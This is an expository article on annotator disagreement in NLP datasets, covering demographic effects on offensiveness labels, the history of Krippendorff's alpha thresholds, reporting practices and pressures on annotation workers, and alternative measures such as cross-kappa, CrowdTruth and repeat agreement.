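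Real datasets resemble this example. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that any one demographic characteristic explained at most 1.7 percent of the variation in labels for the same item in DICES, 2.6 percent in POPQUORN and 6.2 percent in D3CODE. Annotators in the same group agreed with each other at most 3.1 percentage points more often than annotators in different groups.

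Variation within a group can also be systematic, because its members may hold different settled views. A demographic comparison captures only the systematic disagreement between the groups a team has chosen to compare.

Odds ratios can make a group difference look large even when it explains little of the variation in labels. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), Black annotators had 5.5 times the odds of white annotators of labeling a tweet as sexist. But differences between tweets accounted for 92 percent of the variation, which means that annotators agreed almost unanimously on most tweets. Multiplying the odds by 5.5 raises the chance of a "sexist" label from 50 to 85 percent on an evenly disputed tweet, but only from 1 to 5 percent on one that hardly anyone considers sexist. In the same model, being from Africa multiplied the odds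 by 0.06. Combining the two effects gives a Black annotator from Africa about a third of the odds of a white annotator from the comparison region, so neither ratio is very informative alone.

### Predicting one person's labels

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether demographic information helps predict individual labels. It compared three models on 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans. The first learned each annotator's habits from her own labels. The second also had a component for each demographic group, to learn what its members had in common. The third had the same components as the second, but with the annotators shuffled among the groups.

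The real groups were no more useful than the shuffled ones. On women's labels, all three models scored between 62.2 and 62.5 out of 100. The same test for age, education and sexual orientation showed no significant difference for any group.

This result doesn't show that demographics are unrelated to labels, because all three models had already learned from each annotator's own labels, which may contain any information that age or gender would add. Group membership might help more when predicting the labels of new annotators, who have no earlier labels to learn from. Orlikowski and colleagues also tested only one characteristic at a time.

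*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reports that combinations of characteristics contribute substantially to explaining variation between annotators. Combinations can capture experiences that single characteristics miss, but they can also identify individuals. Two genders, ten age bands, four racial groups and three levels of education make 240 combinations, nearly as many as the 262 people who rated offensiveness for POPQUORN. With so few people per combination, a model may learn one person's habits rather than anything the group shares.

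Wang and colleagues offer another explanation for the conflicting results. Individual quirks account for most of the error when a model predicts one person's label, but they partly cancel out when it predicts an average. When they gave language models annotators' profiles and asked the models to reason about the effect, accuracy on individual labels barely changed, from 58.7 to 58.8 percent. But the average squared error in predicting the share of people who would find a text offensive fell from 0.191 to 0.128.

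Some of that improvement may have nothing to do with demographics. A model given only the text may predict the same answer for everyone, making its predicted share of "yes" answers either 100 percent or zero. If adding profiles makes its answers vary at all, the predicted share moves towards the middle, where the true share often lies. Shuffling the profiles, as Orlikowski and colleagues did with groups, would show how much of the gain depends on the profiles being correct.

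### The case for keeping minority labels

Perspectivism is the view that datasets and models should preserve annotators' different judgements instead of reducing them to one label. Its supporters argue that treating disagreement as noise silences minorities. Xu and Jurgens trace early criticism of the single label to Aroyo and Welty, who questioned in 2015 whether there is a single truth behind crowdsourced labels. Plank objects to treating variation between plausible labels as a problem to solve.

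Munir and colleagues make the argument in political terms. They argue that people manufacture "ground truth" through a series of choices, many of them invisible, rather than discovering it. They call it a fallacy to treat annotators as noisy sensors, because statistical models then "misdiagnose pluralism as error". In their view, treating annotators as interchangeable also discards knowledge gained from experience. One of their examples is street safety in the Global South, where men's judgements miss risks that women face.

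The lynching conversation shows how a majority vote can hide a minority's view. At the rates Homan and colleagues report, a majority vote would label the reply unsafe 25 percent of the time with five white raters and 84 percent of the time with five Black raters. If most of a company's annotators are white, its dataset will probably record the reply as not unsafe, with no sign that most Black raters disagreed. More complicated ways of combining votes don't necessarily help. In simulations by Ivey and colleagues, standard models became worse at recovering a minority's labels as the groups diverged.

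It is harder to show that a particular dataset already favours the majority. Pei and Jurgens compared their annotators' offensiveness ratings with the original scores for the same Reddit comments. The original scores had a correlation of 0.66 with the average ratings from white annotators, but only about 0.4 with those from Black and Asian annotators. Pei and Jurgens infer that the original scores may largely reflect white people's views.

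But in a sample that matches the US population, white annotators supply most of the ratings, so their averages contain less noise. Suppose a comment has six ratings from white annotators and one from a Black annotator, and everyone has the same views. Suppose also that any two ratings of the same comment correlate at 0.29, the alpha Pei and Jurgens report. If the white average correlates with the original score at 0.66, the Black annotator's rating will correlate with that score at about 0.42. The gap could therefore appear even if the original scores were not biased towards either group. A fairer comparison would use the same number of ratings per comment from each group.

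### Different views, better knowledge or careless work

A difference between groups doesn't show that both groups are right. Pei and Jurgens conclude that on subjective tasks the differences are valid views and not mistakes, but their analysis shows only that ratings differ. Their conclusion is harder to defend in the study by Sap and colleagues, where people who deny that racial inequality exists tend to rate anti-Black posts as less racist. Those ratings may be sincere and stable, but that doesn't make "not racist" an equally good label.

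Sap and colleagues call such differences biases, and leave open whose perspective a toxicity detector should follow. Davani and colleagues do not treat any culture's labels as more correct than another's. They add that one group calling more content offensive does not by itself mean that moderation rules should be different for that group. A perspectivist can accept all this and still want to keep every label. Keeping them lets a team decide later which views should count, instead of settling that by majority vote without discussing it.

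Without an answer key, differences in knowledge between groups of annotators can look like differences in values or perspective. In POPQUORN's reading task, 459 people answered questions about a passage by highlighting text, and Pei and Jurgens used an answer key to score them from 0 to 1. People with a graduate degree scored 0.06 higher than those who had only finished high school, and people aged 50 to 54 scored 0.12 higher than the youngest group. White annotators scored 0.06 lower than Asian annotators, and Black annotators 0.09 lower. Pei and Jurgens connect the racial gaps to unequal education in the United States.

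Language may play a similar part in D3CODE, where all the comments were in English. People in North America, Oceania and Western Europe said they did not understand a comment about 6 percent of the time, compared with 2 to 4 percent in the other regions. North Americans probably don't understand English comments less well than people in China or Brazil do. People in the other regions may have been more willing to guess at a comment's meaning. If so, some regional differences in offensiveness ratings come from misreading.

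Sometimes a minority of annotators knows more than the majority. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which members of a community and academic annotators labelled gang-related language differently. If the community members understand the slang and the academics don't, the community members' labels deserve more weight. In DICES, safety experts disagreed with the majority of raters on 34 percent of conversations, nearly always because the experts called a conversation unsafe. The experts write the rating guidelines, so they may have recognised violations that the raters missed, or they may be stricter.

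Random disagreement can also produce a gap between groups if one group is more careless. Suppose everyone in both groups considers a comment offensive, but members of one group click "offensive" or "not offensive" at random 40 percent of the time. Only 80 percent of that group will label the comment offensive. They will also label harmless comments offensive more often than the careful group does. Conservatives in the study by Sap and colleagues gave lower ratings to anti-Black posts and higher ratings to harmless swearing, so carelessness could explain some of the pattern. It is less likely to explain all of it, because the researchers used three attention checks. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating raters' sincere beliefs from their errors in DICES needs more work.

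### False positives

The more groups and items researchers compare, the more differences they will find by chance. Homan and colleagues chose the lynching conversation as an illustration, and the gap between Black and white raters on it has an obvious historical explanation. But even if the two groups had identical views, chance would produce a gap at least as wide on a few of the 350 conversations. Someone reading those conversations afterwards could probably think of an explanation for each gap.

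Maurer and colleagues estimated up to 5,264 effects in a single analysis. Even if none were real, about 263 would be significant in ordinary tests at the 5 percent level, so the team used a method that shrinks uncertain effects. One effect that remained after shrinkage still seemed to show that Hindu annotators reacted differently to comments full of slang and misspellings. When the team read the comments, they found that Hindu annotators had happened to receive more of this kind and tended to rate them as not hateful.

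They also randomly split the D3CODE annotators into two halves with similar demographics and analysed each separately. Both halves had rated the same comments under the same instructions, but only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both.

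## How agreement scores are reported and used

Authors of dataset papers often describe disagreement between annotators with a single score and compare it with the usual thresholds of 0.8 and 0.667.

### Where the thresholds came from

In the 1980 remark that Reidsma and Carletta identified as the source of the rule, Krippendorff wrote that correlations between two hand-labelled features "tend to be insignificant" when reliability is below 0.8. Random mistakes have this effect because they dilute a correlation:

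observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first feature × reliability of second feature)

Suppose hostility and sensationalism in newspaper articles have a true correlation of 0.3. The ratings will correlate at about 0.24 if alpha is 0.8 for both features, and at about 0.20 if alpha is 0.667 for both. A correlation of 0.20 is roughly the smallest that is statistically significant in a sample of 100 articles. With 1,000 articles, researchers could detect the relationship at a much lower alpha, so neither threshold follows from the formula alone.

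The formula also requires the disagreement to be random, which was Krippendorff's condition. Systematic disagreement can produce a correlation where none exists. Suppose several coders divide the articles among themselves, each rating both features of every article they receive, and they disagree only because some coders are harsher than others on both features. If the features are unrelated and alpha is 0.8 for each, the ratings will still correlate at 0.20. If alpha is 0.667, they will correlate at 0.33.

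Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, helped bring the thresholds into computational linguistics. Researchers studying conversation were then using several agreement measures that could not be compared with one another and did not allow for chance. Carletta proposed kappa as a common measure and passed on the thresholds from content analysis, with Krippendorff's warning that the acceptable level depends on what the labels are for. The paper does not mention the condition that disagreement be random. A year later, *A Corpus-Based Investigation of Definite Description Use*, a study of phrases such as "the house", cited Carletta for the thresholds and explained them without either condition. Carletta later co-wrote the 2008 paper that criticised the rule.

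Other thresholds are in use. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, note that Krippendorff later called 0.8 the absolute minimum and preferred 0.9. Landis and Koch's 1977 scale is more lenient and labels scores from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" agreement. *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (2026), which compares an AI model's labels for child welfare records with an expert's, still uses that scale. A score of 0.65 is therefore "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale, even though it falls below Krippendorff's minimum. Klie and colleagues call all such thresholds arbitrary.

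### What dataset papers report

Klie and colleagues examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, of which 314 reported human annotation or checking. About half of those 314 papers (156) reported agreement between annotators. Only 54 estimated how many labels were wrong, 67 mentioned a pilot study and 55 mentioned training the annotators. Many of the papers that gave an agreement score did not interpret it, and many calculated it from too few items to support a firm conclusion.

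Readers often can't find out how annotators' votes became labels. Among papers that had to combine several labels for an item, 46 percent didn't explain how and 34 percent used majority voting. Only two or three papers used a statistical model such as Dawid and Skene's or MACE.

Klie and colleagues rated the quality management in 30 percent of the papers as "subpar", meaning that the authors reported almost no checks. They could only judge what was reported, so some of these teams may have done more. But they drew their sample from leading conferences, where they expected practice to be better than average. The first author alone labelled all the papers, though with several rounds of checking, so the survey has no agreement score of its own, and another reader might have set a different threshold for "subpar".

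Teams measure repeat agreement far less often. Abercrombie and colleagues found 56 papers that reported it, only 0.07 percent of the more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics. That percentage understates how common the practice is, because most papers in the archive did not involve collecting labels. But even if only one in twenty did, the 56 papers would be just 1.4 percent of that group.

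### Why teams aim for a high score

In late 2025, Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers about their annotation projects. Seven calculated agreement between annotators. Most of the interviewees who had managed projects tried to get a high score, which they felt they needed for outsiders to accept their labels as valid, although several said that annotators can agree and still be wrong. One described a gap between "what is publishable" and what researchers ought to be doing.

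Another interviewee's project shows how this can change the data. Her team was labelling trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, such as remarks that sexualised a woman. Lawyers and witnesses interrupt each other, so the researchers often couldn't tell whether to count an exchange once or three times. They decided to label longer stretches of text, expecting this to raise agreement. But a stretch in which someone makes the same insinuation three times now counts only once, and the interviewee thought that repetition affects how listeners respond.

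Few of the interviewees had measured repeat agreement, and one doubted that anyone ever had. But eight of the ten looked through some of the labels themselves to see whether they seemed right. They rarely documented these checks, so people who later use the data usually see only the agreement score.

Ten interviews can show that this pressure exists but not how common it is. Harvey and colleagues deliberately recruited people with varied experiences and opinions, and acknowledge that the group is not representative. All ten held research roles in North America, and half worked on legal projects. Companies that buy labels may care less about peer reviewers and more about whether a model trained on the labels works.

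### Reading a high alpha

Readers may take a high alpha as reassurance about problems that it does not measure. *PIVOTS-Bench* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge relationships between people in videos. Each label is a score from −2 to 2 for how one person sees the other, for example as cooperative or competitive. GPT-5 supplied the first set of scores, and human annotators revised 25.3 percent of them. The paper reports an alpha of 0.8125, "indicating that the dataset annotations are reliable".

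Some of that agreement may come from GPT-5. Suppose two annotators start from the same scores, each changes a quarter of them at random, and all five scores are equally common. Alpha will be about 0.47 even though neither annotator has used any judgement. The researchers compared the assisted labels for 35 videos with labels from people working without GPT-5 and found high agreement (0.84). They call this a preliminary check and say it does not show that the method is free of bias.

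GPT-5 then got the highest average score of the five models tested. It may be the best of the five, or the labels may follow some of the same patterns as its answers. Alpha would be high in either case. Agreement among people watching a video also doesn't show what one person in the video thinks of the other.

### Low alpha and rare labels

When alpha is low, authors often point out that one label is much rarer than the other. Suppose two annotators label 100 comments as offensive or not and disagree on ten, five that only the first calls offensive and five that only the second does. The table shows three versions of this example, which differ only in how many comments both annotators call offensive.

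| Both say offensive | Both say not offensive | They disagree | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 0.80 |
| 5 | 85 | 10 | 90% | 0.45 |
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% | −0.05 |

The observed disagreement is always 10 percent, but the expected disagreement falls from 50 percent to 18 percent and then to just under 10 percent, because two labels drawn at random will nearly always match when nearly every label is "not offensive". Carletta gives the same warning about raw agreement, noting that two coders who each use the same label 95 percent of the time would agree on 90.5 percent of items by chance.

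Equally careful annotators can pass the 0.8 threshold on one dataset and fail it on another. If two annotators share the same standards but each clicks the wrong button on a random 5 percent of comments, alpha will be 0.81 when half the comments are offensive and 0.45 when 5 percent are.

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) attribute some of their low alpha scores to rare labels. The three of them, all PhD students, each labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. In four of the studies, fewer than 14 percent of the labels were positive. Raw agreement in those four was 85 to 90 percent, but alpha was only 0.37 to 0.43. If positive and negative labels had been equally common, the same raw agreement would have given alphas of 0.71 to 0.80.

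That comparison is generous. Raw agreement was probably high partly because most of the texts were plainly unrelated to the topic, and the coders would have disagreed more often if more texts had been borderline. Rare labels also can't explain the other low scores. In five more studies with alphas below 0.45, the coders agreed on only 53 to 75 percent of texts, which would keep alpha at about 0.5 or below even if the labels were balanced. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they had no training or practice round, which may have lowered their agreement.

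Unclear instructions also lowered agreement. When the three coders rewrote the instructions for one of these five studies and labelled the texts again, alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Writing the new instructions themselves may have brought the coders' views closer together, but several AI models that followed those instructions also reached alphas of 0.54 to 0.64 with the coders.

Alpha is also less stable when a label is rare. In the second row of the table, changing one label so that the annotators agree on a sixth offensive comment would raise alpha from 0.45 to 0.52. The same change in the first row would raise it only from 0.80 to 0.82.

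### Scores that allow for rare labels

Some teams report a different score when one label is rare. The study of child welfare records gives a "prevalence-adjusted" kappa next to the ordinary one. For two labels, the adjusted kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one, so it is 0.80 in every row of the table. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, James (2026) describes another alternative, Gwet's AC1, which tends to be more stable when labels are unbalanced. AC1 is 0.80 in the first row, 0.88 in the second and 0.89 in the third.

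But in the third row, the annotators never agree that a comment is offensive. Even in the second row, when one annotator calls a comment offensive, the other agrees only half the time. A team could report a score of −0.05 or 0.89 for the labels in the third row, depending on the measure it chose. If the team wants to find offensive comments, the low score is more useful. If it only needs to know that most comments are harmless, the annotators' agreement on the harmless ones matters more.

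Like alpha, these alternatives don't show whether the ten disagreements were slips or settled differences of opinion.

### What low scores cost annotators

Harvey and colleagues' example of managers who refused to pay for low-agreement work comes from *The Making of Performative Accuracy in AI Training* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study based on nine months of fieldwork in China. Zhang and colleagues blame harm to workers on clients' demands for very high accuracy.

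An earlier paper from the same fieldwork, *Conceptualizing Precision Labor in Artificial Intelligence Training* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), reports that clients typically demanded accuracy above 95 percent, and one worker mentioned targets of 98 and 99 percent. Reviewers returned work that fell short, and then quality inspectors and the client's staff checked it again. Penalties for workers included pay deductions, suspensions and compulsory unpaid retraining. The paper draws on 16 interviews and the first author's nine weeks as an intern at an annotation centre, so it can't show how common these penalties are across the industry.

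These targets are for accuracy, not agreement, but without an answer key, a label counts as accurate if it matches what the reviewer or client would have chosen. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) finds the same definition in written instructions for annotators. One set of instructions included a threat to ban workers who weren't accurate enough. Under another set, for labelling laser scans, workers had to cancel any scene in which the points drifted and would not be paid for working on it, although the fault lay in the data.

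A strict agreement target can be impossible to meet honestly. Suppose 10 percent of items have two defensible labels, and annotators and reviewers each choose either one half the time. An annotator who never makes a mistake will match the reviewer on only 95 percent of items and miss a 98 percent target. Her best strategy is to learn which label the reviewer prefers. If all the annotators do this, agreement will rise and the other reading of the ambiguous items will disappear from the data. Munir and colleagues call the result of such incentives "manufactured cleanliness".

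Removing annotators can have the same effect. In Klie and colleagues' survey, 39 papers reported dropping annotators. One way to choose whom to drop is to measure how often each person disagrees with the majority. Suppose a fifth annotator joins the camps dataset and always agrees with A and B. C and D now disagree with the majority on six of the 18 items. If the team drops them, alpha rises to 1, and anyone who sees only the final score will think the annotators never disagreed. Klie and colleagues advise teams to find out why annotators disagree before discarding their labels, and to pay the people they remove unless there is compelling evidence of extensive fraud.

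## What a fuller measure of dataset quality would report

To find out why annotators disagree before discarding their labels, a team needs information that alpha leaves out. A full report on a dataset would answer five questions:

- How much of the disagreement would recur if the same annotators labelled the same items again?
- Where is the disagreement? It may come from a few items, one annotator, a group of annotators or a badly defined label, and each needs a different remedy.
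- If other people from the same population labelled the items, how close would their vote shares be to the recorded ones? Anyone who uses the label distribution depends on this.
- Which population do the annotators stand for? A 60/40 split among American crowdworkers is weak evidence about Brazilian teenagers.
- Do the labels capture the concept they are meant to capture?

Several existing measures answer one or two of these questions. None answers all five.

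### Finding where the disagreement is

In *DKPro Agreement* (2014), Meyer, Mieskes and colleagues present software that calculates agreement separately for each label, item, annotator and pair of annotators. They intend these figures for diagnosing systematic disagreement, which they think researchers often overlook. In their example, borrowed from Krippendorff, three annotators sort nine items into four categories. Alpha is 0.64 overall, 0.71 for category 2 and 0.38 for category 1.

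The labels explain the low figure. The annotators disagree on three items, and on all three only the first annotator chose category 1. Alpha between the other two is 0.84. The obvious next step is to ask the first annotator what she thinks category 1 means. She may have misread the definition or noticed something the others missed, and with only one round of labels, the team can't be sure she would make the same choices again.

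Breaking a reliability score down by annotator can matter more than any other breakdown. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, alpha ranged from 0.22 to 0.75 between batches that annotators labelled under the same guidelines, a spread that a single alpha for the whole dataset would not show. The researchers attribute the variation mainly to who labelled each batch, since batches with high and low alpha did not differ in topic or round.

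Newer tools extend such breakdowns to more complicated tasks. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) adapts alpha to images in which annotators draw boxes around objects, and separates disagreement about an object's position from disagreement about its category. It counts an object that one annotator missed as a disagreement, not as missing data. For tasks in which annotators may tick any number of labels, Menzner and Leidner (2026) show in *Multi-Label Agreement* that the overall score is a weighted average of the scores for each label. With a score closely related to alpha, the weight is 2p(1 − p), where p is how often annotators tick the label. A label that annotators tick half the time therefore counts about 13 times as much as one they tick 2 percent of the time. If few comments contain threats, annotators could disagree completely about which ones do, and the overall score would hardly change.

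These tools calculate each breakdown separately. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, link them. They reason that careless annotators should not make a clear item look ambiguous, and that ambiguous items should not make careful annotators look careless. Their method scores items, annotators and labels together:

item quality = average agreement between pairs of annotators on the item, weighted by the quality of both annotators

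annotator quality = (average agreement with each other annotator) × (average agreement with everyone else's votes combined)

label quality = how often a second annotator chooses the label when a first one does

The annotator formula gives more weight to clear items, and the label formula gives more weight to clear items and good annotators. Every score starts at 1, and the program recalculates all the scores until they stop changing.

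In the 18-item example, where four annotators agree on twelve items and split two against two on six, the method identifies the disputed items by giving them a quality score of 0.33, against 1 for the others. But all four annotators score 0.83, whether they form the same two camps each time or the split changes from item to item. Dumitrache and colleagues suggest that agreement with other annotators can reveal "communities of thought", but a team has to look at agreement between individual pairs of annotators to see them, because the average is the same in both cases.

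The method also treats agreement as a sign of good work. Suppose a fifth annotator joins the camps dataset and always sides with A and B. The quality scores settle at about 0.87 for the larger camp and 0.76 for C and D, whose labels have not changed. When the method weights the votes on the split items by quality, the larger camp's share rises from 60 to 63 percent. The wider method, described in *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), also counts how many labels each annotator ticks, since someone who ticks everything will overlap with everybody.

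### Comparing two populations

A team can find out whether its labels depend on whom it recruited by having a second pool of people label the same items. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, developed a version of kappa for this design. It compares only labels from different pools:

cross-kappa = 1 − (disagreement between pools on the same item ÷ disagreement between pools on randomly paired items)

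*Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* (Unofficial Google Data Science) works through an example in which two pools of two people label the same four items. This gives 16 cross-pool pairs of labels on the same item and 64 across all items. The labels disagree in 25 percent of the 16 pairs and 44 percent of the 64, so cross-kappa is about 0.43.

A low cross-kappa might mean that the pools differ, or only that people within each pool disagree a lot. A second formula allows for that:

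normalised cross-kappa = cross-kappa ÷ √(agreement within pool 1 × agreement within pool 2)

The normalised figure is 1 if the second pool reproduces the first perfectly, no matter how low the agreement is within each pool. Wong and colleagues tried both measures on four million judgements of facial expressions in videos, made by annotators in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur.

| Emotion | Pools | Agreement within each pool | Agreement between pools | Normalised |
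|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Annotators in Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur saw contentment in different videos, although agreement within each city was about as high for contentment as for sadness. Reporting only the agreement within each city would hide this difference. Both groups had the same videos, platform and labelling template, so the difference comes from the annotators, though perhaps from how they understood the word "contentment" and not from how they read faces.

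The normalised figure is sensitive to small differences when agreement is very low. For contemplation, agreement was 0.05 within Mexico City, 0.12 within Budapest and 0.07 between them, which gives a normalised figure of 0.90. If agreement between the cities had been 0.04, the figure would have been about 0.5, and a difference that small could easily be noise in a smaller dataset. Wong and colleagues list confidence intervals as future work.

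Cross-kappa treats the annotators within a pool as interchangeable, so it can only reveal the division the team has chosen. In the camps dataset, if A and B form one pool and C and D the other, agreement is 1 within each pool and 0.40 between them. If A and C form one pool and B and D the other, agreement is about 0.4 within each pool and 0.67 between them, and these figures no longer show the camps.

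Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, apply the same idea to demographic groups. They divide agreement within a group, which they measure mainly with alpha, by the group's agreement with everyone else:

group association index = agreement within the group ÷ agreement between the group and everyone else

An index above 1 means group members agree more with one another than with outsiders. To see whether an index could be due to chance, the researchers repeatedly shuffle the demographic profiles among the annotators and count how often the shuffled groups produce an index at least as extreme. They shuffle whole profiles because one person's ratings are not independent of each other.

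In the DICES ratings of 350 chatbot conversations, neither age nor gender alone had a significant index. White men had the highest index, 1.26, the only one still significant after correcting for the number of tests. Their agreement was 0.22 with one another and 0.17 with everyone else. Asian women had the lowest index, 0.54, meaning they agreed more with outsiders than among themselves. Prabhakaran and colleagues take a low index as a sign that a group contains subgroups with different views. In the camps dataset, for example, a group consisting of A and C would have an index of about 0.5. The DICES groups were small, however, with only nine White men and nine Asian women.

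A group can also have a high index when its members agree little with each other, if they agree even less with everyone else. In the offensiveness ratings from 21 countries, the highest index was 2.2, for people over 50 in the region that includes China. Agreement was only 0.14 within that group and 0.06 between the group and everyone else.

Unequal carelessness can produce the same pattern as different views. Suppose two groups see the items alike and use two labels equally often, but members of the second group click at random 40 percent of the time. The careful group's index is 1.67 and the careless group's is 0.6. The normalised cross-kappa is correctly 1, because it divides by both groups' internal agreement, while the index uses only one group's. A team that calculates the index should therefore report both groups' internal agreement too. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that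 their method needs more work to distinguish disagreement worth keeping from disagreement caused by poor training.

### Would another panel give the same vote shares?

Averages are more repeatable than individual labels, and a standard formula from psychology, the Spearman-Brown formula, predicts by how much. If r is the reliability of one label, the reliability of an average of k labels is:

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

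Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, point out that researchers often use averaged labels but report only the reliability of single ones. Their example is WordSim-353, a widely used dataset in which 13 people rated the similarity of 353 pairs of words from 1 to 10. The reliability of one rating is 0.59. For the average of 13, the formula gives 13 × 0.59 ÷ (1 + 12 × 0.59), or about 0.95. Wong and Paritosh checked the method by collecting the ratings twice more from online workers. Between those two rounds, single ratings had a reliability of 0.57 and averages of 13 had a reliability of 0.94. Using only two ratings per item, the formula predicted well how reliability rose as more ratings were averaged.

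The reliability of individual ratings and the reliability of their average can differ enough to change a reader's opinion of a dataset. POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings have an alpha of 0.29, which is far below the usual thresholds. But each comment has about nine ratings, and the reliability of their average is about 0.79. Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both figures, one for the labelling process and one for the data that people use.

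The formula applies to averages of numbers, including yes-or-no answers coded as 1 and 0. Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes, so a team that uses them has to repeat the labelling or simulate a repeat by resampling the votes it has. The formula also assumes that the new annotators come from the same population as the old ones.

Even when that holds, a high figure for individual items doesn't guarantee that totals will replicate. In the 18-item example, the formula gives the average of four votes a reliability of about 0.84 in both the camps dataset and the mixed one. If the four annotators were replaced with four others from a population evenly divided on each disputed item, the share of yes votes on a disputed item would vary with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. If people divide differently on every item, these variations partly cancel out, and the share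 of yes votes across the whole dataset has a standard deviation of about 3 points. If the population consists of two camps, the shares on the disputed items all vary together, and the standard deviation for the whole dataset is about 8 points.

The number of labels an item needs depends on what the team wants to know. If 60 percent of a population would say "yes", the share of "yes" labels in a sample of five has a standard error of 22 percentage points, and the majority will be "no" 32 percent of the time. The standard error falls to 11 points with 20 labels and 5 points with 100.

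Training a model takes fewer labels per item, because the model learns from many items at once. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, used ChaosNLI, a dataset of 3,113 language-inference items with 100 labels each. Kohli trained models on label distributions built from 3 to 100 labels per item and compared them with models trained on majority labels. With ten labels per item, the models made 87 to 95 percent of the possible improvement in matching the human distribution. Learning which items divide people took 20 to 50 labels per item, because that depends on the shares of the less popular answers, which a small sample estimates badly. Kohli expects the two goals to need different numbers of labels in other tasks too, though the exact numbers may differ.

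Kohli also tested an alternative to collecting extra labels, which was training the model to be slightly uncertain about every item. The model's uncertainty then correlated with people's disagreement at 0.45 to 0.49, no better than after training on majority labels. Training on the full label distributions gave a correlation of 0.64.

*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) examines how many annotators a team needs to attribute polarisation to particular groups of annotators. It finds that 20 per item are enough and that adding more brings little improvement. Some variability remained however many annotators there were.

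More labels per item usually mean fewer items. To estimate how common offensive comments are, a team with a fixed number of labels does best to spread them as widely as possible:

variance of the estimate = (variance between items + variance within items ÷ labels per item) ÷ number of items

Giving each item two labels instead of one halves the number of items but reduces only the second term inside the brackets. With one label per item, though, the team learns nothing about disagreement. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) likewise notes that the best allocation depends on the goal and cites work by Dorner and Hardt showing that, for some comparisons between two models, it is better to spend a large budget on more items than on repeated labels.

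### Three datasets with the same alpha

None of the measures so far shows whether the same person would give the same answer twice. In the mixed dataset, the annotators split differently on each disputed item, which could reflect settled personal readings or random answers. The 18-item example therefore has three versions, which are the camps dataset, the mixed dataset with settled readings, and the mixed dataset with random answers.

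| | Two camps | Stable personal readings | Coin flips on the split items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Agreement between pairs of annotators | 100% within camps, 67% across | 78% for every pair | About 78% |
| Agreement with own earlier labels | 100% | 100% | About 83% |
| The same, on split items only | 100% | 100% | About 50% |
| Alpha in a second round | 0.56 | 0.56 | About 0.67 |

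A team needs both pairwise agreement, which distinguishes the camps from the other two versions, and repeat agreement, which distinguishes the coin flips. It also needs repeat agreement for the disputed items alone, because the overall figure of 83 percent looks respectable but comes mostly from items that nobody found difficult.

Each version calls for a different response. If annotators fall into two camps, the team should find out what divides them, then either choose a rule or keep a separate set of labels for each camp. If each annotator has a stable personal reading, there may be no single rule to write, and the team needs more annotators to estimate how opinion divides on each item. If the answers are coin flips, the team should look at the items and instructions and consider letting annotators answer "can't tell", because more votes will only bring each disputed item closer to 50/50.

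An option to abstain matters because repeat labels can't show why people waver. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* describes three situations that all produce a 50/50 vote when people have to choose: everyone is inconsistent, half the people firmly hold each view, or nobody has a preference. Repeat labels identify the firm split, but only an option to abstain separates the other two.

Even with repeat labels, subtracting annotators' disagreement with themselves from their disagreement with one another can overstate how much of the disagreement is lasting. In the coin-flip dataset, different annotators disagree 22 percent of the time in the first round, and annotators disagree with themselves about 17 percent of the time. The gap of nearly 6 points suggests that a quarter of the disagreement is lasting, but none of it is. The first round overstates how much the four coin-tossers disagree because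 they happened to split evenly on all six items, which would occur only once in about 360 attempts. The Estonian subjectivity study may have had the same problem.

Comparing labels across rounds solves the problem:

lasting disagreement = (how often one annotator's first label differs from another's second label) − (how often an annotator's first label differs from her own second label)

In the coin-flip version, both rates are about 17 percent and the difference is zero. In the other two versions, the rates are 22 percent and zero, so all the disagreement is lasting.

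A team can estimate this for a whole dataset with a few hundred repeat labels, but can hardly do so for single items. For each question, the simulations in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* used 512 ordinary labels, up to 64 pairs of repeat labels and up to 64 labels with an option to abstain.

### Checking validity

Stable, well-located and replicable labels can still measure the wrong thing. Harvey and colleagues borrow several kinds of check from the social sciences. The earliest is whether the guidelines cover the concept being measured. Before labelling began, one of their interviewees asked people who knew the relevant theories to rate each label's definition for clarity, brevity, practicality and fit with the theory.

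Another check is whether the labels contain information they shouldn't. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which a model could predict which annotator had written an example in widely used tests of language understanding. This is a problem if the dataset is supposed to measure language skills, because it also reflects the annotators' habits. But a model should be able to tell annotators apart if they were giving their own opinions, so how to interpret the result depends on what the team meant to measure.

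A third check compares the labels with related labels already backed by good evidence. This is often impossible, because other datasets define the concept differently or don't define it at all. Harvey and colleagues cite a review in which a third of the text collections labelled for negation had no guidelines.

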